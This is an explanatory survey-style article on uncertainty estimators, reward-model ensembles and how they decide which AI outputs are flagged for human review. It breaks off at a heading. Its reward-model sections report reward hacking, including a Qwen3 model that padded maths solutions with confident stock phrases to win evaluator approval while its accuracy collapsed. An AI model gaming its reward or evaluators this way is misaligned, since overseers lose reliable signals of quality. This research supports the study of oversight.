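# How the choice of uncertainty estimator changes which AI behaviours get flagged as risky

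## How an uncertainty score becomes a flag

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that measures how much to trust a model's individual outputs. It uses uncertainty estimators, which are procedures that score each input, answer or action of an AI system, with higher scores meaning less certainty. A case is flagged when its score crosses a threshold. The system answers or acts as usual unless there is a flag, in which case the output is handled differently, often by having a person review it. Researchers have proposed dozens of estimators based on different ideas about what uncertainty is. These estimators do not all rank the same cases as most uncertain, so the choice of estimator partly determines which outputs get checked.

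In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the formal definition of this practice to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out how many cases a classifier must leave unanswered to reach a given accuracy. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks using one of the simplest scores available, the probability the network assigns to its top answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts this history and extends the method to language models that can stop partway through an answer.

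### From question to flag

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI assistant whether a cello can travel in the cabin. The system runs its language model ten times on the question, and a simple estimator calculates the share of answers that contradict the most common one. The model puts the cello in its own seat in six answers and in the overhead locker in four, so the score is 0.4. This is above the airline's threshold of 0.3, so the system flags the question.

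The airline decides what happens next, and that choice doesn't depend on the estimator. The assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer or act. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also counts hedged and partial refusals as abstention. The assistant can instead escalate the case to a person or a stronger system for a decision. A milder response is to let the model look things up. The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, described in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), answers directly when its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise calls external tools.

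The airline could have chosen its threshold of 0.3 by looking at past questions with known answers and finding the score above which errors became too common. It could also have based the threshold on how many questions its staff can review. If they have time to read 100 of every 1,000 questions, the review rate (the share of all cases that the system escalates) is 10%, and the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. Papers often report coverage instead, which is the share of cases that the system handles alone (here 90%). When the review rate is fixed, which cases get flagged depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

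### What the flag should catch

Most research on language models uses the flag to catch wrong answers. Researchers still have to decide what counts as wrong, because a long answer can be partly right. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies mark an answer wrong when some quality measure falls below a cut-off. They note that these cut-offs have been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

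A flag for out-of-distribution inputs should go up when an input is unlike those the model was trained or calibrated on, for instance when a customer writes to the airline in a language that is rare in the training data. The model may still get the answer right. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) points out that unfamiliar data need not lead to an error and that errors also occur on familiar data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can therefore discard valid predictions and accept wrong ones.

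Once the assistant can issue refunds and cancel bookings, a mistake may be impossible to undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) proposes using uncertainty scores to decide when such systems should hold back or defer to human oversight. But a model can be confident that it is carrying out an instruction correctly even when the instruction is harmful, such as cancelling three hundred strangers' flights. Wen and colleagues treat low confidence and conflict with human values as separate reasons to abstain, and note that confidence is a poor way to model value conflicts. Claude Code, a deployed coding agent, checks for danger directly instead of using uncertainty. A separate classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes its targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside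 the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives mass deletion of files as an example.

### Two reasons for being unsure

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself and would remain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Somebody who knows no Swahili is at fifty-fifty on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can resolve only the second by looking it up in a dictionary.

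The distinction matters when a system can refuse, wait or ask, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter when the system has to answer regardless. If a customer with two bookings writes "please change my flight", the request is ambiguous, and the system can easily resolve it by asking which flight. A question about a pet rule that the airline introduced last week has to go to somebody who knows the rule.

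Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the situation is modelled. If the assistant can see the customer's calendar, the ambiguity about the two flights may vanish. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with the coin, whose toss one could predict better than chance given its full physical state. Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" means. The critique *Position* (2025) finds that some define it as disagreement between models, others by how many candidate models remain plausible, and others by how well the training data supports the prediction. If exactly two models remain plausible and they contradict each other, disagreement is at its highest but the number of candidates is nearly at its lowest. So two estimators labelled "epistemic" can rank the same cases differently even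 when both work correctly.

### Calibration and AUROC

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it assigns each of a set of answers an 80% chance of being right, 80% of them are right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUC) is about ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is chance. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which ties count half. With S for the score:

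AUROC = P(S_bad > S_good) + ½ P(S_bad = S_good)

An estimator can be well calibrated but rank answers badly, or the reverse. Suppose 4% of the airline assistant's answers are wrong, and an estimator gives every answer a 4% chance of being wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help choose which answers to review. Now suppose another estimator gives every wrong answer a score of 0.02 and every right answer 0.01. Those scores are poorly calibrated as probabilities, but the AUROC is 1 because every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves more generally that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores preserves every comparison and every tie, and therefore the AUROC.

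### Disagreement of scale and disagreement of order

Two estimators disagree in scale when they rank cases in the same order but give them different scores. Their rank correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how similarly two scores order the same cases, is then exactly 1. At a shared threshold of 0.3, one may flag 5% of cases and the other 60%, but moving one threshold makes both flag the same cases. Two estimators disagree in order when they rank different cases as most uncertain, and moving a threshold can't fix that.

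Recalibration mostly changes the scale of uncertainty scores. Rabanser and Papernot show that if it preserves their order, the system accepts exactly the same cases at any given coverage as before. They also tested recalibration on three sizes of network using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, consistently improved calibration but barely moved the networks towards an ideal ordering of right and wrong answers. It can reorder cases slightly because it rescales the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Averaging five independently trained networks helped most, since averaging does reorder cases. These image classifiers are small by today's standards, but the argument about order is mathematical and applies to any score.

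Some recalibration methods change the order of the scores without improving it. The method Vashurin and colleagues call binned replaces each score with the average quality of the answers in its bin, which can reorder cases unpredictably, and they recommend a method that preserves the order. Applying one threshold to scores on different scales can also change how cases rank against each other. In a small example in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a measure that accounts for each class's own scale gives an AUC of 0.778, while pooling all the scores into one list gives 0.597.

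*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) measured both sorts of disagreement on one task. It combined 11 open models with different prompts and ways of extracting a score to make 880 "raters", then applied each to 189 interviews. The scores measure depression severity rather than uncertainty, but they also become flags at a threshold, in this case 10 points. Typical configurations of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80 against the participants' own questionnaires. Per 100 people, however, the Qwen rater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who should screen positive, while the Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss one.

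Lin separates the two components with an identity. The share of cases on which two raters decide differently equals the gap between their flag rates plus twice the smaller of two shares (the cases only the first rater flags and the cases only the second flags). Pairs of raters with AUROCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants on average, and unequal flag rates accounted for 38 of those 40 points. This split can understate the effect of order, because when one rater flags almost everybody, the other has little chance to flag somebody different. Lin therefore had every rater select the same number of participants. Among the raters with finer-grained scores, pairs still decided differently on 18% of participants, and when each selected only its top tenth, 46% of one rater's selections were missing from the other's.

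Resetting the thresholds with 40 labelled participants cut the original disagreement from 40% to 20%. Disagreement then stopped falling, at about the level expected from the equal-places figure. The models all had at most 21 billion parameters and did not write out any reasoning, and Lin acknowledges that frontier models may differ.

### A thousand requests

Disagreement of order is easiest to see when the review rate is fixed. Suppose the airline's assistant receives 1,000 requests in a day, and 40 of them would do harm if it carried them out: a refund to a stolen card, say, or the cancellation of somebody else's ticket. Two estimators, A and B, each score all 1,000 and each flag the top 100. Each catches 30 of the 40 harmful requests. On any ordinary scorecard they are twins. The full count looks like this:

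| | Requests | Harmful among them |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both flag | 50 | 24 |
| Only A flags | 50 | 6 |
| Only B flags | 50 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 850 | 4 |

The flag overlap between A and B, the share of one estimator's flagged cases that the other also flags at the same review rate, is 50/100 = 0.5. The Jaccard overlap divides the shared flags by all the cases that at least one estimator flags, which gives 50/150 = 0.33. Two unrelated estimators would share 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 flags by chance, so A and B are clearly related, but they are not interchangeable. Twelve of the forty harmful requests would get human review under one estimator but not the other.

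Raw agreement makes this hard to see because most of it comes from requests that neither estimator flags. A and B make the same decision on 900 of the 1,000 requests, but neither flags 850 of those. Two independent estimators that each flag 10% of requests would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors still match on 90.5% of items.

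Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical decisions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to test whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. The networks of that time agreed closely with one another but little more than chance with people, which accuracy figures alone could not have shown.

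When the two flag rates are equal, a kappa of 0.44 is what would result if B copied A's decision on 44% of requests and decided the rest independently at the same flag rate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. With unequal rates, kappa cannot reach 1 however similar the rankings are, so a comparison of estimators should fix the review rate first. It should also use many cases, because Klein and colleagues find that the 95% interval around a kappa can still be 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

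A table of AUROCs would show none of the difference between A and B. AUROC compares every harmful request with every harmless one, 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs in all, and gives the share in which the harmful request scores higher. Which harmful request sits where makes no difference to it. Start from A's ranked list. Let six of the harmful requests that A caught trade places with six that it missed, and let 44 of its false alarms trade places with 44 harmless requests further down. The new list matches every figure in the table for B. Yet each position still holds the same type of request as before, harmful or harmless, so the AUROC is identical to the last decimal place and so is the catch rate at every possible threshold. With other trades the number of shared flags could be anything from 20 to 100. (It can't go below 20, because two sets of 30 drawn from the same 40 harmful requests must share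 at least 20.)

Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all possible cut-offs, while a review desk uses only one. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives the example of a lender who has money for three loans and funds the three highest-scoring applicants. The model with the higher AUROC can be worse at choosing which three to fund.

### The families of estimators

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations score uncertainty by how much the outputs of several models trained for one task, or several variants of one model, disagree. Other estimators use signals from a single language model, such as the probabilities it assigned to its own words, the spread of meanings among its sampled answers (semantic entropy), the confidence rating it outputs when prompted (stated confidence), or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Density methods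 score an input by its distance from the training data. Conformal prediction takes a score from any of these methods and uses cases with known answers to build a conformal set, a set of candidate answers sized to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

Advocates of these families disagree about whether gaps in a model's knowledge can be detected from that model alone, or only by comparing it with a second model that learned something different. Ensembles are a very strong baseline in classification, as Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge, but they require repeated runs and several stored copies of the weights, which is difficult with large models. Those who prefer single-model signals disagree about whether to rely on the model's stated confidence or on its behaviour and activations. The guarantee that comes with conformal sets ordinarily holds on average over all cases, and people disagree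 about how useful that is. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a patient wants to know how reliable a test is for her in particular. When the flag is meant to stop dangerous actions, people also disagree about whether uncertainty is the right thing to measure.

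## Measuring disagreement among models: ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Suppose the airline's assistant learned its pet policy from past decisions, in which staff let small dogs into the cabin and turned full-grown pigs away. It could have learned that dogs may fly in the cabin, or that small animals may. Both rules fit every past decision. If a customer asks about a rabbit, a model that learned the dog rule answers no with full confidence, and its output doesn't reveal the other rule. But if the airline trains several models on the same decisions, some may learn one rule and some the other. Their disagreement about the rabbit shows that the past decisions don't determine the answer.

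Disagreement between models can be used to score uncertainty because many settings of a network's parameters make similar predictions on a finite training set but may disagree on new inputs (Gleave and Irving, 2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*). A single network's own probabilities are a poor substitute, according to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). The last step of a classifier, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities. Far from the training data, the raw scores can keep growing, and the softmax turns a large score into a probability close to 1, so the network can be extremely confident where it has no evidence. Averaging over many plausible networks reduces this overconfidence because they extrapolate differently.

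These methods assume that the models disagree on inputs the training data don't cover, and most of the dispute about the methods is over whether this assumption holds.

### Where the different models come from

The Bayesian approach gives every setting of the weights, θ, a probability in light of the training data (the posterior) and averages the predictions of all settings accordingly. Nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network, so practical methods average over M settings instead:

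p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_M)]

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the θs.

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Every member trains on the whole dataset, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the members' probabilities. They also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, a common technique with decision trees, but results got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member learns from less data. A five-member ensemble requires five training runs, five stored networks and five passes per input, though the work can run in parallel.

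Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each example, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. They then average the outputs and use the spread as the uncertainty. This works on any network trained with dropout and requires T passes per input.

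"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" reports an experiment in which networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii made predictions well beyond the data. The ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left on during prediction, the value was still absurd but came with a wide error band, so a threshold on the uncertainty could have flagged it.

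Gal and Ghahramani derive dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, because any sensible posterior has to depend on that data. They find it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, and report that their ensembles of separately trained networks matched or outperformed dropout.

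The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. If a small change ruins the fit, the data pinned that weight down. If the fit barely changes, many other values would have done as well. The method converts this curvature into a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values and widest in the flat directions. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several of these methods, gives the resulting score for a final linear layer:

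u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Here z is the list of features the network computes from the input, and H is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose there are two features, one common in the training data with a curvature of 100 and one rare with a curvature of 1, and no interaction between them. An input with a value of 1 on the common feature and 0 on the rare one scores √(1/100) = 0.1. If the values are swapped, the score is 1, ten times as high. The method needs one training run and no repeated passes. But H has a row and a column for every weight it covers, which makes it impractical for billions of weights, so researchers usually apply the method to the last layer or another small part of the network.

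SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, also fits a Gaussian, but estimates its width from how the weights move during training. If the learning rate is kept fairly high late in training, the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions instead of settling. SWAG saves the weights at intervals and uses their average as the centre of the Gaussian and their spread as its width. It then draws new sets of weights from the Gaussian and averages their predictions.

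| Method | What varies | What it averages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the data | Outputs of separately trained networks | M training runs, M stored networks, M passes per input |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are active | Outputs of T passes through one network | T passes per input |
| Laplace | Weights, within a Gaussian based on curvature | Outputs over that Gaussian, by formula for a linear layer | One training run plus the curvature matrix |
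| SWAG | Weights, within a Gaussian based on late training | Outputs of networks drawn from that Gaussian | Some extra training, a stored summary of the saved weights, one pass per draw |

Dropout, Laplace and SWAG all produce variations of a single trained network. The members of a deep ensemble are trained from different random initialisations and can reach quite different solutions, which is the main reason to spend the extra compute on them.

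### Two inputs with the same entropy

Once there are several predictions, something has to reduce them to one number. The usual choice is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 100/0 prediction has an entropy of 0. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard decomposition:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

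The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and it usually serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, so it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

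Suppose an ensemble of two models receives two requests to the airline. The first is from the customer who has bookings for Tuesday and Friday and didn't say which flight to change. Both models put 50% on each booking. The second is the question about whether the rabbit may fly. One model puts 100% on yes and the other puts 100% on no.

| Request | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
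|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Friday? | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Rabbit: yes or no? | 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Staff who have time to review only one of these can't choose by total entropy, because the two are tied. Mutual information selects the rabbit, and expected entropy selects the booking. The models, their outputs and the review rate are the same throughout, so the summary statistic alone changes which one is flagged. An airline that reports only "ensemble uncertainty" leaves out which statistic it used, and that choice determines which customer gets a human answer.

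Most real cases fall in between. If one member predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, the total entropy is again 1 bit, of which 0.47 is expected entropy and 0.53 is mutual information. The variance of the predictions splits in the same way, into the average variance within members and the variance between them. In practice, the two parts may not separate ambiguity from ignorance so neatly.

If both members are certain of the same wrong answer, total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information are all zero, so none of them can flag the error.

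### Adapters and prompts

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model five times, so they usually share one pretrained model and vary a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a set of much smaller matrices, called an adapter, whose effect is added to that of the frozen weights. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applies the older methods to adapters. Its deep ensemble averages several independently fine-tuned adapters, its dropout baseline averages several predictions with dropout left on, and its Laplace baseline fits the Gaussian to an adapter after training. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) also cites a version of SWAG for adapters.

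Adapters are small, but an ensemble of them still takes more time and memory to train than a single adapter. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a deep ensemble needed about three times the training time and peak memory of a single adapter. The paper's proposed Bayesian adapter needed 1.23 times the training time and almost no extra memory.

An ensemble takes more compute than a single model but does not always give better uncertainty estimates. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) uses a single adapter with random noise in its weights, and the amount of noise depends on the input. When predicting an electronic property of porous crystals, the adapter's uncertainty tracked its errors more closely than the disagreement within an ensemble of trained adapters did. This is only one task, and an unusual one for a language-model technique, but the result counts against assuming that adapter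 ensembles give the best uncertainty estimates.

Varying the prompt is even easier, because it needs no training and works on models whose weights the airline cannot see. The airline could put the rabbit question to one model in five different wordings and count how often the answers differ. But all five answers come from the same weights, so if the model learned only the dog rule, it may give the same confident no every time. Varied prompts show how sensitive the model is to wording, which is useful, but they are weak evidence of what a differently trained model would have answered.

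Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tried a related shortcut in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They prompted large models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to represent a diverse human population and return a range of scores for a text, wider where people would disagree. They then converted the range's width into a variance. This simulates a committee with a single model, so the quality of the estimate depends on how well that model can describe a spread of opinion.

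### Reward models and the errors they share

The largest test of these ideas on language models has been in training rather than in answering questions. A reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers, then gives any answer a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose the best of several answers. But optimising against the scores favours answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point the scores keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. An obvious defence is to use an ensemble of reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree about it.

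Early results with reward models were discouraging. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to judge summaries. All members started from the same pretrained model and differed in their final layer and in the weights given to the training examples. When another model supplied the labels, so that the true probabilities were known, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error never exceeded 0.36. Having people label the summaries on which the members disagreed most worked no better than having them label summaries chosen at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared starting point was the cause. Fine-tuning works because a model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps the members alike.

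Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were much more positive in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five small reward models on these labels. The models shared a pretrained base and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The models' scores were combined by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the scores.

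In one set of experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models selected the one it scored highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization. Using the mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can raise it.

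Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during training with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when they optimised the mean, but only about 20% when they used the variance penalty. So in this set-up the language model was drifting towards answers on which the members disagreed, and disagreement was a useful warning sign.

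Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion about shared pretraining directly. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The accuracies of these 25 models on ordinary validation data varied by only about one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

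In the same experiment, when one reward model scored an answer highest, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. The gap persisted at larger model sizes. An ensemble built from a single pretraining run would therefore have underestimated the risk in the answers that optimisation selects.

Pretraining the members separately improved results. Reward models with 3 billion parameters chose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with the original model's output. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time on average when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble with one shared base did, and 90% when an ensemble with five separate bases did.

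Separate pretraining did not remove the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, the assistant trained for helpfulness began to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and dropped their numbers, since a summary that claims little is rarely wrong. The ensembles did not penalise these changes, because every member rewarded them. The members had different starting weights and somewhat different pretraining text, but they had learned from the same preference data, which, for instance, slightly favoured longer summaries. They all extrapolated that slight preference in the same direction.

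The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models with random label noise, which can lead ensemble members to make different mistakes that the ensemble can detect. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, whose regularities bias every member in the same direction. Both used models that are small by today's standards.

Variance among reward models' scores can also overstate their disagreement. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, both favour the same answer by the same margin, yet the variance of their scores is large. Such offsets may explain some of the spread that Banerjee and colleagues found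 when they trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data. The ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent arbitrary offsets by adding a training term that keeps the scores centred around zero. *RewardUQ* does the same for its ensembles and warns that researchers often overlook this step. Without it, a threshold on ensemble variance can flag answers only because the models' scores have different offsets.

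### How the methods compare on reward models

Most studies of reward-model uncertainty test whether one method helps, but *RewardUQ* compared four. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and one of eight LoRA adapters. The others are Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks and a Laplace approximation on a single linear layer. The base models came from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout were run only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because they need more compute. *RewardUQ* trained each method on three preference datasets and evaluated it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

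No method scored highest in every setting. Laplace, the simplest of the four, did so in most, but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Laplace and the small networks rely on the frozen model's features, and they did much better on the Skywork models than on generic ones. On generic models they trailed the adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from generic models, could have done better with a different base. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence.

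These rankings need some care when the purpose is flagging. Each method gives an answer a score and a margin of uncertainty, and a comparison of two answers counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The ranking formula then rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, without holding the number of unconfident cases fixed. One of the paper's own illustrations has two models that each get 100 comparisons right and 10 wrong:

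| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 40 | 70 |
| Right and unconfident | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong and confident | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong and unconfident | 8 | 5 |

If a person reviewed every unconfident case, A would catch 8 of the 10 errors in 68 reviews, and B would catch 5 in 35. With the setting used for the main results, the formula gives A a score of 0.33 and B a score of 0.52. Preferring B is reasonable only if avoiding 33 reviews matters more than catching three more errors. A higher rank also doesn't show that a method puts errors nearer the top of a review queue of fixed length.

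*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates alone, so it can't show which method would detect reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness as ensembles, because it doesn't measure how far an answer is from the training data.

### How much diversity helps

Defenders of ensembles can accept these results and reply that the members were too similar. The gain from 87.3% to 90% with separate pretraining supports this argument, and it came from changing only the random seeds. Varying more of the network also seems to help. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only a final linear layer. *RewardUQ* penalises each ensemble member for moving far from its own random starting point, so that the members don't all converge.

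Resampling the training data is meant to make ensemble members more diverse, but it weakened them in the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from it. Pretraining several frontier models for one ensemble would be extremely expensive, so a more practical option is to combine models that different companies have already trained.

How much such a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

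J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them reaches 2. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for combinations of reward models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, drew panels from five judge models in three families and estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true value may be higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and they prove that noise in those scores cannot be distinguished from an error that all judges share. When judges chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, all five together still picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. The model writing the answers was tiny and solved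 only 3% of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger systems.

Mixing model families did not stop reward hacking in an experiment that Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. The reward was the probability an evaluator assigned to "yes" when prompted about whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but much later in training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

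Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different families: the Qwen3 model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. This smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse. The model found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. The evaluators were small models, and all four learned from large amounts of human text, so it is not very surprising that they shared a tendency to favour confident phrasing.

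Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores can rule out this kind of failure. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge overrates it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, with zero disagreement. Greater diversity among the judges makes the second case rarer, but detecting it requires outside information about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

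In the experiment with the Qwen3 model, the late collapse did not occur when Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when they provided answers to 10% of the problems, and slipped only slightly when they provided 1%.

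## Using one model's own signals: sampled answers, stated confidence and probes

An airline that can't afford to train five language models may need only one. Supporters of single-model signals argue that one large model already contains usable information about its own reliability, and that the remaining problem is extracting it. They start from pretraining, which rewards a model for giving the actual next word of a text a high probability and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Because the text comes from many writers who disagree with one another, a model that predicts it well has to spread its probability when several continuations are plausible. A model trained on the pet policies of a hundred airlines might therefore show doubt about the rabbit, while one that learned only the dog rule shows none.

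Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They presented multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

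Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The target for each trivia question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for everybody, so the researchers also compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which general difficulty alone can't explain.

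Researchers read out this information in four main ways, which differ in what they require:

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text of the answers (probabilities optional) | About ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | None |
| Stated confidence | Text, or token probabilities for one variant | At most one short extra prompt | Optional, in the prompt |
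| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none | Required for training |

### Token probability

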